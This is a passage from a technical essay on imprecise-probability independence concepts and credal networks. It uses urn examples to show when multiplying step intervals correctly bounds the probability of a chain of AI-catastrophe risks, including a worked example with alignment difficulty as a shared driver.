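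When variables have infinitely many possible values, such as a date or an amount of damage, the independent natural extension may not exist (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2015). *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (De Bock, 2018) recovers both existence and factorisation by replacing Walley's consistency condition with an older one due to Williams.

The size of the joint set is a practical obstacle. Fabio Cozman's *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* contains a chain of only four binary variables whose independent natural extension has more than six million extreme points. Estimators can avoid listing these points by solving a linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints, but De Bock notes that the program grows exponentially with the number of variables.

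For some structures, credal networks under epistemic irrelevance avoid this problem. Such a network has an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents, and each variable has a credal set for each combination of its parents' values. Once a variable's parents are known, the other variables that are not downstream of it are irrelevant to it. If no variable has more than one parent, the algorithm of de Cooman and colleagues updates beliefs about a variable in time proportional to the size of the network. Under strong independence the corresponding problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow.

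In these tree-shaped networks, irrelevance and strong independence give the same range for a later variable when an estimator has observed earlier ones. The ranges can differ when the estimator reasons backwards, for instance from a failed safety test to an earlier hidden flaw. Irrelevance then gives a range at least as wide as strong independence does.

### Which concept to prefer, and what happens after a revision

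Couso, Moral and Walley disagreed about which concept to use when there is no random mechanism behind the variables. Walley expected the epistemic concepts to apply most often, because they need no assumption about such mechanisms. Couso and Moral thought strong independence would be enough if the processes behind the variables were causally unrelated, though all three accepted that nobody had yet justified this in terms of bets. De Cooman and colleagues agree with Walley when a credal set represents an expert's beliefs, because those beliefs may be imprecise in themselves, with no exact model behind them, and strong independence can then give ranges that are too narrow. Walley's position seems more natural for a step such as "alignment turns out to be hard", which has no random mechanism behind it.

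Cozman objects that epistemic independence may be lost when one of the marginals changes. He takes two events, x and y, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and judges them epistemically independent. The independent natural extension has six extreme points, four of which are products of marginals. An expert then reports that y has probability exactly 0.4. Since x and y were judged independent, it seems reasonable to update all six distributions by setting the probability of y to 0.4 and leaving the probabilities of x given y unchanged. The probability of y given x then ranges from 8/23 to 5/11, or about 0.35 to 0.45. Learning x now changes the probability of y from exactly 0.4 to this range, so the two events are no longer epistemically independent. (Cozman prints a range of 2/5 to 4/7, which does not follow from his six distributions, but his conclusion holds.)

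The problem comes from the two extreme points that are not products. One of them gives y a probability of 4/9, and x a probability of 1/2 if y occurs and 2/5 if it doesn't. The probability of y given x is then 0.5, the top of the permitted range. Lowering the probability of y to 0.4 and leaving the other two unchanged moves the probability of y given x away from 0.5.

The problem has a limited effect on a chain of risks. In Cozman's example, the probability that both events occur still lies between 0.16 and 0.20, the correct product interval. An estimator can also avoid the problem by rebuilding the joint set from the revised marginals, because an exact probability for y leaves only distributions in which x and y are stochastically independent. Estimators who revise one step at a time must rebuild the whole set after each revision. Cozman regards this as a serious defect and proposes that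 independence should hold after any such change of belief. He proves that, with convex marginal sets, this stronger requirement leads to strong independence.

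## Strong independence: separate random mechanisms

Strong independence is closer to ordinary independence than the epistemic concepts are. Two steps are strongly independent if their joint credal set is the convex hull of all products of one marginal distribution from each step's set. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed the concept as "strong confirmational irrelevance", and Couso and colleagues report that most writers who model independence with imprecise probabilities have adopted it.

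In the urn example, the concept applies when the draws are physically separate. The probability of two reds is then the product of the two urns' probabilities of red, so it lies between 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The joint set has four extreme points:

| Red balls in first and second urn | Red-red | Red-white | White-red | White-white | Same colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
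| 8 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 5 and 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Four combinations of endpoints are enough because, with the second urn's contents fixed, the probability of any event changes linearly with the first urn's probability of red, so it is smallest and largest at the ends of the range. The same holds with the urns swapped. A chain of n steps that each occur or fail has at most 2ⁿ such combinations, or 64 for six steps.

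The probability that the balls have the same colour lies between 0.38 and 0.62 under strong independence. The range is about 0.32 to 0.68 under epistemic independence, 0.30 to 0.70 under epistemic irrelevance in one direction, and 0 to 1 under unknown interaction. Strong independence and both epistemic concepts give the same range for the probability that both balls are red.

### What must be true of the draws

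Couso and colleagues list four conditions under which strong independence is the right model:

1. Each outcome comes from a random experiment with one definite, though unknown, probability distribution.
2. Those distributions lie in the credal sets given for the steps.
3. The experiments are stochastically independent.
4. The estimator knows of no relationship between the two distributions that would rule out some combinations of them.

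Strong independence combines two properties. The first three conditions justify independence in the selection, meaning that every extreme point of the joint set is a product distribution. The fourth condition is independence of the marginal sets, which is also the starting assumption of unknown interaction.

Independence in the selection is weak by itself. Suppose that the twenty balls in the two urns are either all red or all white. Each case gives a product distribution, so the definition holds, yet the colour of a ball drawn from one urn determines the colour of a ball drawn from the other. De Campos and Moral (1995), in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities*, use an example of the same form to argue that having each distribution factorise is not enough. They require the whole joint set to be the product of the marginal sets, which is strong independence.

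Epistemic independence doesn't exclude such links either. In the linked urns, where all seven unknown balls share a colour, the range for the second ball is still 0.3 to 0.7 after the first draw, whichever colour came up. A red first ball had probability 0.8 if the unknown balls are red and 0.5 if they are white, so drawing one is evidence that they are red, but the usual way of updating a credal set discards these likelihoods. De Campos and Moral define a kind of conditioning that keeps them, and prove that irrelevance in this stricter sense, combined with independence in the selection, is equivalent to strong independence.

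An estimator who asks only "would my range for step two change if step one happened?" can therefore miss a link between the steps. They should also ask whether learning that step one happened would make one end of the range more believable than the other.

### The same unknown probability twice

Sometimes the estimator knows that the same distribution governs both experiments but doesn't know which distribution it is. Couso and colleagues call this repetition independence. The joint set is the convex hull of the products of each distribution in the credal set with itself.

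In one example, two urns have identical contents, each holding five red balls, two white and three that could be either color. If the probability of red is p, the probability of drawing white from the first urn and red from the second is (1 − p)p, which is 0.25, 0.24, 0.21 or 0.16 for the four possible contents. Strong independence gives a range from 0.10 to 0.40, because it allows eight red balls in one urn and five in the other. The range for two reds is 0.25 to 0.64 under either strong independence or identical contents, since both ends come from urns with equal contents.

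Repetition independence suits statistical problems in which the same experiment is repeated many times. In a risk chain, it would fit a single safety test that developers apply to two unrelated products, with the same unknown miss rate for both. It wouldn't fit Carlsmith's six steps, which are so different that nobody thinks they all have the same probability.

### Could a one-off event qualify?

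The urns meet the first three conditions because someone filled them and someone draws from them. Walley and his co-authors, Couso and Moral, disagree about whether the first condition is needed when there is no such mechanism. Walley keeps it and prefers the epistemic concepts, because strong independence has no distributions to multiply if an outcome has no definite unknown distribution. Couso and Moral drop the first condition and keep a causal version of the third.

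Their view lacked a justification in terms of bets in 1999, but one is now partly available. Cozman reports in *Independence for Sets of Full Conditional Probabilities, Sets of Lexicographic Probabilities* that strong independence follows from infinite exchangeability, or from finite exchangeability together with epistemic independence. A person treats a series of trials as exchangeable if their probabilities would stay the same with the trials in a different order. They would swap a ticket on the third trial for the same ticket on the tenth, so the judgement is about bets and not about physical chances. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, their probabilities for an infinite series are a weighted average of cases in which the trials are independent and have a fixed chance.

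With two steps in each trial, the person must also accept reordering one step's outcomes while the other's stay in place. Otherwise, the steps could still be dependent within each trial. The resulting distribution is an average of product distributions, and it belongs to the strongly independent set if the long-run frequencies fall within the ranges for the two steps.

This helps with repeated events, but an AI takeover would happen at most once. An estimator could imagine a long series of histories like ours and treat them as exchangeable, but they would have to decide which histories count as like ours, and that depends on what they were unsure about.

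The physical conditions are no easier to meet. An urn has contents and a random draw from them. Whether alignment turns out to be hard looks more like contents without a draw, since the methods developers try either will work on the systems they build or won't. If the question has a physical chance at all, that chance may be 0 or 1, which is outside a range such as 0.3 to 0.7. That range describes someone's beliefs, and the second condition fails along with the first. Other steps do involve something like a draw, such as whether a random audit picks the conversation in which a system's intentions show.

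Couso and Moral's causal condition is weaker, but Carlsmith's chain doesn't meet it either. His third, fourth and fifth premises concern the same AI systems, built by the same developers, so the processes behind them are causally connected.

Conditional step probabilities make stochastic independence unnecessary, so the fourth condition is the remaining issue. A one-off event can meet that condition because it doesn't require a random mechanism. Carlsmith's chain probably doesn't meet it, because the same error about alignment may affect several of his figures.

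### Averages that are not products

Because the definition takes the convex hull, the set contains distributions under which the steps are dependent. For example, the equal-weight average of the first and last rows of the urn table gives probabilities of 0.355 for two reds, 0.295 for red then white, 0.145 for white then red and 0.205 for two whites. Under this average, red has probability 0.65 on the first draw and 0.5 on the second, so independent draws would give two reds a probability of 0.325, not 0.355.

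For two steps, the gap has a simple formula. Let one product distribution have marginals a₁ and b₁ and the other a₂ and b₂, and give the first a weight w. The probability of both steps under the average exceeds the product of the averaged marginals by

w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

For the urns, the gap is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.03. It is zero exactly when the two distributions have a marginal in common, so averaging the first two rows of the table, which have the same first urn, gives a product.

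De Campos and Moral prove that if a joint set is convex and contains only product distributions, at least one of its marginal sets contains only one distribution. For steps with two outcomes, the formula shows why. If two members of the set have different first marginals, they must have the same second marginal, or their average would not be a product. A third member with a different second marginal would, for the same reason, need the same first marginal as both of them, which is impossible because theirs differ.

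An estimator who has a range rather than a single value for both steps must therefore give up either convexity or the requirement that every distribution in the set be a product. Strong independence keeps convexity and requires only the extreme points to be products. Cozman uses the term complete independence for the other option, which requires every distribution to be a product but allows the set to be non-convex.

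Under complete independence, if step C is independent of step A, and independent of step B once A is known, then C is independent of A and B together. This rule, which can fail under epistemic independence, lets an estimator check a step against the earlier ones one at a time. But complete independence also holds for the urns whose balls are all red or all white, so it allows links between the probabilities.

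### Does the convex hull add anything real?

Couso and colleagues work with convex sets because, they say, convexity makes no difference to behaviour. A set and its hull give every bet the same lowest and highest expected value, so a person accepts the same bets with either. They note an exception for repetition independence. For example, a ticket on the two identical urns that pays 3 if the balls are white and red in a given order and 1 if both are red has expected value 3p − 2p², where p is the probability of red. This is 1.12 at both p = 0.7 and p = 0.8. If the estimator first takes the hull of the marginal set, p = 0.75 becomes possible and the value rises to 1.125.

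Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, object to convexity more broadly. They credit the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the simplest case, that the set of all distributions making two given propositions independent is not convex. They disagree with Levi, who regards any average of conflicting distributions as a permissible way to resolve the conflict. They argue that experts may disagree about the probabilities but agree that two events are independent, and that averaging their distributions can lose that independence. If one expert gives each of two independent steps a probability of 0.1 and another gives each 0.5, the average of their joint distributions gives a probability of 0.13 that both steps occur. Independence would require 0.09, the product of the averaged step probabilities (0.3 × 0.3).

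The right figure depends on why the experts differ. If one expert is correct about both steps, and the estimator thinks each is equally likely to be that expert, the answer is 0.13, because the occurrence of the first step is evidence for the higher estimate of the second. If the expert who is right about the first step is equally likely to be right or wrong about the second, the answer is 0.09.

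Kyburg and Pittarelli also use the numbers 0.1 and 0.5 to argue that the average leads to losses. Someone tosses a coin twice, and the agent knows only that the tosses are independent and that heads has a probability p between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent posts odds from the even average, which gives two heads 0.13 and heads then tails 0.17. An opponent sells the agent a ticket paying $100 on two heads for $13, and buys from the agent a ticket paying $150 on heads then tails for $25.50. Both prices are fair by the agent's odds, but the opponent's expected gain is

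−250p² + 150p − 12.50 dollars,

which is zero at the two ends of the range and positive everywhere between them, with a peak of $10 at p = 0.3.

A similar pair of bets also defeats odds that respect independence, so the argument proves less than it seems to. Suppose the agent treats the tosses as independent with heads at 0.3. The opponent pays the agent $9 for a ticket that pays $100 on two heads, and sells the agent, for $18, a ticket that pays $60 if the first toss is heads. Both prices are again fair by the agent's odds, but the opponent's expected gain is 100p² − 60p + 9, or 100(p − 0.3)², which is positive for every p except 0.3. In both cases, the agent's mistake is to quote a single price for each bet when the probability is unknown. An agent who bets by lower and upper probabilities would pay at most $1 for the opponent's first ticket on two heads and ask at least $37.50 for the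 one on heads then tails.

Kyburg and Pittarelli's argument about choices between several options is stronger. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. They give a problem with three actions and two distributions. One action has an expected value of 3.56 under the first distribution, where the best action has 4.38, and 2.94 under the second, where the best has 3.13, so the rule does not permit it. It is the best of the three under the even average of the two distributions, and the convex hull contains that average, so taking the hull makes the action permissible.

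The urns show how this can depend on independence alone. Suppose someone must take one of two bets or decline both. Bet A applies only if the first ball is red, and then wins 1 if the second is white and loses 1 if it is red. Bet B applies only if the first ball is white, and then wins 1 if the second is red and loses 1 if it is white. Each bet also carries a sure bonus of 0.01.

If the draws are independent, bet A is favourable when the second urn gives red with probability below 0.5, and bet B when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both are worth the bonus. So declining is never the best choice under a product distribution. Under the average calculated above, each bet is worth −0.06 + 0.01 = −0.05, so declining is best. Levi's rule therefore allows declining for someone who uses the hull, but not for someone whose set contains only products.

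Comparing bets one at a time with doing nothing cannot reveal this difference, so writers who define beliefs through acceptable bets do not find it. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane developed a theory of rational choice that treats choices among three or more options as basic, and in which a set and its hull can lead to different choices. In *Sets of probability distributions, independence, and convexity* (2012), Cozman connects work of this kind with Kyburg and Pittarelli's results and considers what it implies for complete independence. Kyburg and Pittarelli later dropped the convexity requirement in *Set-based bayesianism* (1996) but kept Levi's rule for choosing.

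An estimator who only wants the range for a catastrophe's probability can ignore the dispute, because taking the convex hull doesn't change the lower and upper probabilities. The dispute matters to someone who picks a single distribution from the set as a best guess, or who uses the set to choose among several policies. If the case for independence is good, I see no reason for such a person to include dependent distributions just to make the set convex.

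### Strong extensions of credal networks

A chain with several causes or branches needs a credal network, which gives each variable its own local credal sets. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) compares two ways of combining these local sets into a joint set. The strong extension is the convex hull of all joint distributions formed by choosing one extreme distribution from every local set and multiplying them as in an ordinary Bayesian network. The epistemic extension requires only that each variable's probabilities stay within its local set, whatever the values of the variables that are not downstream of it. It is at least as large as the strong extension because it lets a variable's probabilities vary with other variables that don't directly influence it.

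A small example has two unconnected variables, each equal to 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and a third variable that records whether they match. The lower probability of a match is 1/2 under the strong extension and 5/11, or about 0.45, under the epistemic extension. The 5/11 comes from a distribution in which each variable is a little less likely to be 0 when the other is 0 than when it is 1.

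The gap can be wider when the evidence is indirect. In another of their examples, a hidden state influences a second hidden state, and each has a visible sign. An observer sees the second state's sign and wants the probability that the first state's sign has a certain value. The lower probability is 4/7 (about 0.57) under strong independence and 13/28 (about 0.46) under irrelevance. Irrelevance lets the probability of the observed sign depend on the value of the unobserved one, so the observation can be stronger evidence against the value in question.

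The narrower ranges often cost more to compute. Mauá and colleagues give these results, where "fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size:

| Network and question | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states with visible signs, asking about the last state | Fast | Fast |
| Tree, with at most one parent for each variable | NP-hard | Fast |
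| At most one path between any two variables | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Several paths between some variables | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The label in the last row marks a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder still than NP.

The two concepts differ on trees because strong independence requires a single choice from each local set to serve every branch of the calculation, and the choice that lowers the answer on one branch may raise it on another. Irrelevance allows a different choice on each branch, so an algorithm can make the choices one at a time. Mauá and colleagues prove the hardness result for trees by encoding the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a choice between two extreme distributions, and finding the exact bound would reveal whether an equal split exists. For the last state in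 a chain of hidden states, the best separate choices are consistent, so both concepts give the same answer.

The hardness results have exceptions. If every variable has only two values and there is at most one path between any two of them, an algorithm called 2U computes the strong bounds quickly. In 2013 nobody knew of a counterpart for irrelevance. Under strong independence, approximate methods also run fast on networks that are sparse enough and whose variables have few values.

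Hardness describes how computing time grows with the size of the problem, and most risk chains are small. Suppose a shared driver with three possible values affects six steps, and the estimator gives each step a range for each value. For a fixed distribution over the driver, the 18 ranges have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of endpoints, which a computer can check in moments.

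## When multiplying the step intervals gives the right answer

An estimator who only wants the probability that every step occurs often doesn't need to choose among the independence concepts, because most of them give the same range. They give different ranges for other events, such as drawing balls of the same colour from two urns.

### Five assumptions compared

Random set independence applies when a random process with known probabilities settles each step in some cases and leaves it open in others. Couso and colleagues illustrate it with a variation on the urns in which the balls of unknown colour are still unpainted. After one ball is drawn independently from each urn, a painter colours any unpainted ball red or white by an unknown procedure. The first ball is red with probability 0.5, white with probability 0.2 and unpainted with probability 0.3. For the second ball, the probabilities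 are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Both balls are unpainted with probability 0.12, and the painter may then make the colours match, make them differ, or choose in any other way.

Before any painting, the colours already match with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.21 and differ with the same probability, so the probability of a match lies between 0.21 and 0.79. If the first ball is red, the range for red on the second widens from 0.3–0.7 to 0.21–0.79, so random set independence does not imply epistemic irrelevance.

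The table gives the ranges for four questions about the urns. Couso and colleagues calculated the first column, and the others follow from the same definitions.

| Assumption | Same colour | Both red | At least one red | First red, once the second is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Random set independence | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
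| Epistemic irrelevance (first ball to second) | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| Epistemic independence | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Strong independence | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.80 |

Drawing two reds is the urn version of "every step occurs". For this event, four of the five concepts give exactly the product interval, and only unknown interaction gives a different one.

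### Why most of the concepts agree on a chain

Couso and colleagues report this agreement for any event that puts a separate condition on each draw. Under epistemic independence, both the lower and upper probabilities multiply in chains of any length. De Cooman and colleagues note that strong independence has the same property. De Cooman and Miranda (2007) prove it in *Forward Irrelevance* for the weaker judgement that the earlier steps are irrelevant to each later one.

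One of the conditions may be that a step fails. For example, the range for a near miss, in which every step but the last occurs, is the product of the ranges for the earlier steps and the range for the last step's failure.

The agreement extends to any event that never becomes less likely when a step occurs. The proof below, which is not from Couso and colleagues, works backward from the end of the chain, and an example shows how.

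Suppose that an accident happens if at least two of three safeguards fail. The safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.5 to 0.8, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.4, and learning how the earlier ones fared doesn't change the range for the next. The lowest probability of an accident is then found as follows:

1. Just before the third safeguard operates, an accident is certain if both of the others have failed and impossible if neither has. If one has failed, the probability is at least 0.2.
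2. Just before the second operates, suppose that the first has failed. The accident then has probability 1 if the second fails too, and at least 0.2 if it holds. The lowest average gives the 1 as little weight as possible, so it uses 0.3 for the second safeguard: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the first has held, the lowest value is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
3. At the start, the lowest value is 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.25.

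Each calculation uses the lower end of the range, whatever happened before. This is true in general. Just before a step with probability p, the event's probability is

p × (its probability if the step occurs) + (1 − p) × (its probability if the step fails).

The first bracketed value is at least as large as the second, so the expression is smallest when p is at its lower end. Since that same p applies after every earlier history, this minimum is still at least as large when an earlier step has occurred as when it has failed. The argument can therefore be repeated for each earlier step.

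The lowest accident probability thus comes from a single product distribution with every step at its lower end. This distribution belongs to the strongly independent set, the smallest in the table. Epistemic irrelevance allows more distributions but gives no lower value, so epistemic independence, which lies between the two, must give the same lower end. The same reasoning applies to the upper ends, and the accident has a probability of at most 0.712.

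Random set independence gives the same range for a different reason. For the lower end, any step that the random process leaves open counts as not having occurred, so each step occurs independently with its lower probability. For the upper end, open steps count as having occurred.

Unknown interaction is the exception. The backward calculation needs a range for each step that still holds after the earlier outcomes, but unknown interaction puts no limit on how far one outcome can change the probability of the next.

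The product rule also applies to the size of the damage, because De Cooman and Miranda prove it for non-negative quantities as well as for events. In the three-step event tree described earlier, the catastrophe has a probability between 0.03 and 0.224. If the expected number of deaths in such a catastrophe is between 1 million and 10 million, the overall expected number of deaths is between 30,000 and 2.24 million.

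### Where the choice of concept matters

The backward argument fails when a step's occurrence makes the event more likely after some histories and less likely after others. One example is the event that exactly one of two balls is red, since the second ball must be white if the first was red and red if the first was white. Such an event matters in a risk estimate if, say, the danger comes from only one of two rival states having a weapon.

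Under epistemic irrelevance, the worst case can use a 0.7 probability of red after a red ball and 0.3 after a white one, so the probability of ending with exactly one red is 0.3 after either colour. Strong independence requires the same probability of red in both cases, so a value that makes this event unlikely after one colour makes it likely after the other. This raises the lower end of the range to 0.38. With two balls, exactly one is red when the colours don't match. The ranges for a match are symmetric around 0.5, so the ranges for exactly one red are the same.

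The choice also matters when someone reasons back from a later outcome to an earlier one, as in the last column of the table. Suppose a bet applies only if the second ball is red, and then wins 1 if the first was red and loses 1 if it was white. Under epistemic or strong independence, its expected value is between 0 and 0.42, so a person who accepts it cannot expect to lose. Under epistemic irrelevance or random set independence, its expected value is between −0.20 and 0.50, so declining may be better.

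The independence concepts also agree when the payoff rises with some steps and falls with others, as long as the direction of each step's effect never changes, since a step that lowers the payoff can be replaced by its failure, which raises it. For example, a ticket might win 1 if the first ball is red and lose 1 if the second is red. Its expected value lies between 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. These bounds hold even under unknown interaction, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the marginals.

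Such a ticket is sensitive to linkage, though. In the linked urns, whose unknown balls share a colour, the ticket is worth either 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 or 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so it is favourable in both cases. But an estimator who has only the two separate ranges would have to allow for a loss.

Multiplying all the lower ends is also a mistake when the final payoff may be negative. Suppose a government will launch an emergency response if the first step of a chain occurs, with probability 0.5 to 0.8. If launched, the response has an expected value between −1 and 2. The lowest overall value is −1 × 0.8 = −0.8, because a harmful response lowers the overall value most when it is most likely. Multiplying the two lower ends gives −0.5, which is too high. De Cooman and colleagues state the general rule for independence concepts that factorise in this way: a negative lower value is multiplied by the upper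 probability of the earlier steps.

### Conditional intervals need no independence

So far, the estimator has had a range for each step by itself and a judgement about how the steps relate. An estimator who gives conditional ranges can get a valid interval without that judgement.

Suppose that, under every admissible distribution, the probability of step i given all the earlier steps lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. By the chain rule, the probability of the catastrophe is the product of these conditional probabilities. None of them is negative, so the product lies between l₁ × l₂ × … × lₙ and u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, however strongly the steps depend on each other. Taking the convex hull doesn't change this, because a conditional probability under an average of distributions is a weighted average of their conditional probabilities.

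For example, widening each of Carlsmith's six figures by 0.1 in both directions, stopping at 1 for the last, gives a product interval of about 1.6% to 12.7%. If each range contains the right conditional probability, this interval contains the right probability for the whole chain, even though his premises concern the same AI systems and developers.

The interval may still be wider than it needs to be. Its lower end is a possible value only if some admissible distribution puts every conditional step probability at its lower end at once. Likewise, its upper end is possible only if some admissible distribution puts every step at its upper end. (There is one exception. If a step's lower end is 0, the product is 0 as soon as that step is at 0, whatever the others are.)

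For the linked urns, multiplying the step intervals gives the right answer for some outcomes but not others. The probability of drawing two reds is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 if the unknown balls are red and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if they are white, and these are exactly the ends of the product interval. The probability of drawing a white ball and then a red one is 0.14 or 0.15, but the product interval runs from 0.06 to 0.35. Both ends of the product interval are possible when a link raises or lowers the probabilities of all the steps together. Neither is possible when the link raises one step's probability while lowering another's, as when two safeguards compete for one fixed budget. In a chain of six steps, one such pair is enough to make the interval too wide.

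An estimator can check the lower end by describing a situation in which every step has its lowest probability and seeing whether the evidence rules it out. If it does, the interval is still safe, but its lower end is too low. The upper end needs a separate check because one end can be exact when the other is not.

### The same condition in three fields

The product interval is exact when every value in one step's range is possible whatever values the other steps take. Researchers in imprecise probability, credal networks and economics have each studied this condition.

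Walley's marginal extension theorem starts from a credal set for the first variable and, for each outcome of that variable, a credal set for the second. It establishes that there is a least committal joint model consistent with all of them. The model's lower values come from the same backward calculation that de Cooman uses on event trees. De Cooman and colleagues note that, with exact probabilities, this calculation is the law of total probability.

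An appendix to *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* extends the theorem to three variables, and Miranda and de Cooman later proved it for any finite number. They also showed that some exact model always attains the lower value, as on de Cooman's event trees, because any choice at one point in the chain can be combined with any choice at the others.

The marginal extension is the right joint set for an estimator who knows only the conditional ranges. If the estimator also knows of a link between the steps, the right joint set is a smaller set inside the marginal extension.

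Miranda notes that the theorem applies when each new piece of information refines the previous ones, as happens in a chain of risks. When variables have infinitely many possible values, marginal extension can disagree with natural extension, a simpler method. In Miranda's example with two quantities between 0 and 1, natural extension gives an event a lower probability of 0, while marginal extension gives it 1. The two methods agree for steps that either occur or fail.

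Researchers call a credal network separately specified when a person building an exact model can choose from each local credal set without regard to the other choices. Mauá and colleagues study networks of this kind. The alternative is to list whole tables of probabilities and require the person to pick one table at a time, which can record links between the choices.

Under separate specification, the probability of step two if step one occurs can vary separately from both the probability of step one and the probability of step two if step one fails. Only its separation from the probability of step one affects the chance of a catastrophe, because the calculation never uses the probability of step two if step one fails. An estimator can therefore ignore links between a step's probability when the previous step occurs and its probability when the previous step fails, but not links between the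 probabilities of different steps.

In economics, the condition is called rectangularity. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, study people who judge a plan by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions, or priors. Epstein and Schneider assume dynamic consistency, meaning that someone who will prefer one plan to another whatever they learn next should prefer it now. This assumption leads to updating each prior by Bayes' rule and to rectangular sets, in which any member's probabilities for the next step can be combined with any other member's probabilities for what follows.

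When a set is not rectangular, someone who compares options by their lowest expected value can abandon their own plan, as the linked urns show. Suppose someone holds a ticket that pays 1 if the first ball is white and the second red, and a dealer will buy it for 0.4 if the first ball is white. Keeping the ticket has an expected value of 0.14 or 0.15, depending on the colour of the unknown balls. Agreeing in advance to sell is worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 or 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The lowest value is 0.14 for keeping and 0.08 for selling, so the person plans to keep the ticket. But once the first ball turns out to be white, the probability that the second is red may be as low as 0.3, so they sell the ticket for 0.4.

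The conflict disappears if they add the missing combinations of probabilities. The set then becomes the three-urn set that illustrated epistemic irrelevance, and the lowest value of keeping the ticket is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 from the start. They prefer to sell the ticket both before and after the first draw.

Ceron and Vergopoulos, in *Objective rationality and recursive multiple priors*, give axioms for people who start with a set of distributions that objective information supports and judge each option by its lowest expected value over the set's rectangular hull. The hull is the smallest rectangular set that contains the original set. For a chain of risks, this rule amounts to using the product interval even when the steps are linked.

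That may suit someone who must make a plan and stick to it, but it means the person with the ticket acts as if the unknown balls didn't share a colour, despite knowing that they do. An estimator who only reports a range has no plan to keep consistent, so has little reason to discard a link that they can justify.

### Marginal intervals multiplied anyway

The guarantee for conditional intervals does not carry over to marginal ones. Suppose each of six steps has a marginal probability of 0.3, and the estimator gives every step a range of 0.25 to 0.35. All six ranges are correct, and multiplying them gives an interval from about 0.02% to 0.18%.

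Suppose that each step after the first has probability 0.4 once all the earlier steps have occurred. The true probability of the chain is then 0.3 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.31%, which is well above the interval. The error in each factor is modest, but using 0.3 instead of 0.4 five times makes the product too small by a factor of more than four. If the earlier steps made later ones less likely, the product would be too large.

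An estimator can safely multiply marginal ranges when they can justify judging the earlier steps epistemically irrelevant to each later one. Otherwise, they have to ask for conditional ranges or use the wider bounds for unknown interaction.

Whether the product interval can be trusted therefore depends on what kind of ranges the estimator has:

| What the estimator has | Product interval | Explanation |
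|---|---|---|
| Conditional ranges, with every combination of values possible | Exact | All steps can be at their lower ends together, or at their upper ends together |
| Conditional ranges, with some combinations ruled out by a link | Safe, perhaps too wide | It contains the right answer, but a joint credal set may give a narrower range |
| Marginal ranges that would stay the same after the earlier steps, with no known link | Exact | The ranges can serve as conditional ones |
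| Marginal ranges, with each step at least as likely once the earlier ones have occurred | Safe at the lower end only | The upper end may be too low, and the smallest of the steps' upper probabilities is a safe replacement |
| Marginal ranges, with nothing known about how the steps relate | May miss the right answer | The bounds for unknown interaction are safe, but often very wide |

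## A shared driver behind several steps

In the linked urns, one unknown fact, the shared colour of seven balls, changes the probability of red in both urns. An unknown that changes the probability of more than one step is a shared driver. Estimates of AI risk have at least two shared drivers. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build capable AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, and timelines are how soon capable AI systems arrive.

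In the example from Couso and colleagues, the link leaves the product interval exact for two red balls but makes it too wide for a white ball followed by a red one. For two balls of the same colour, the link raises the lower bound from 0.38 to 0.50 and leaves the upper bound at 0.62. The value 0.38 requires eight red balls in the first urn and three in the second, which the link rules out.

These results hold for an estimator who has no view about the driver itself, but most estimators do have one.

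Suppose the estimator learns that a painter coloured all seven balls red with some probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and all of them white otherwise. Red then has a probability between 0.56 and 0.68 on the first draw and between 0.38 and 0.54 on the second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.213 to 0.367 for two reds. The correct range is 0.232 to 0.396, because two reds have probability 0.56 under red paint and 0.15 under white. The product interval now excludes the possible values above 0.367. A red first ball is evidence that the painter chose red, which makes a red second ball more likely, and multiplying the separate ranges ignores this.

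### Hard or easy alignment: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Alignment is either hard or easy, and the probabilities of three steps depend on which it is.

| Step | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed: developers put a highly capable system into wide use | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Misaligned: the system pursues goals that its developers did not intend | 0.8 | 0.3 |
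| Not corrected: attempts to fix or stop a misaligned system fail | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Within each column the steps are stochastically independent, so alignment difficulty is the only connection between them. The estimator's probability that alignment is hard, called q, lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

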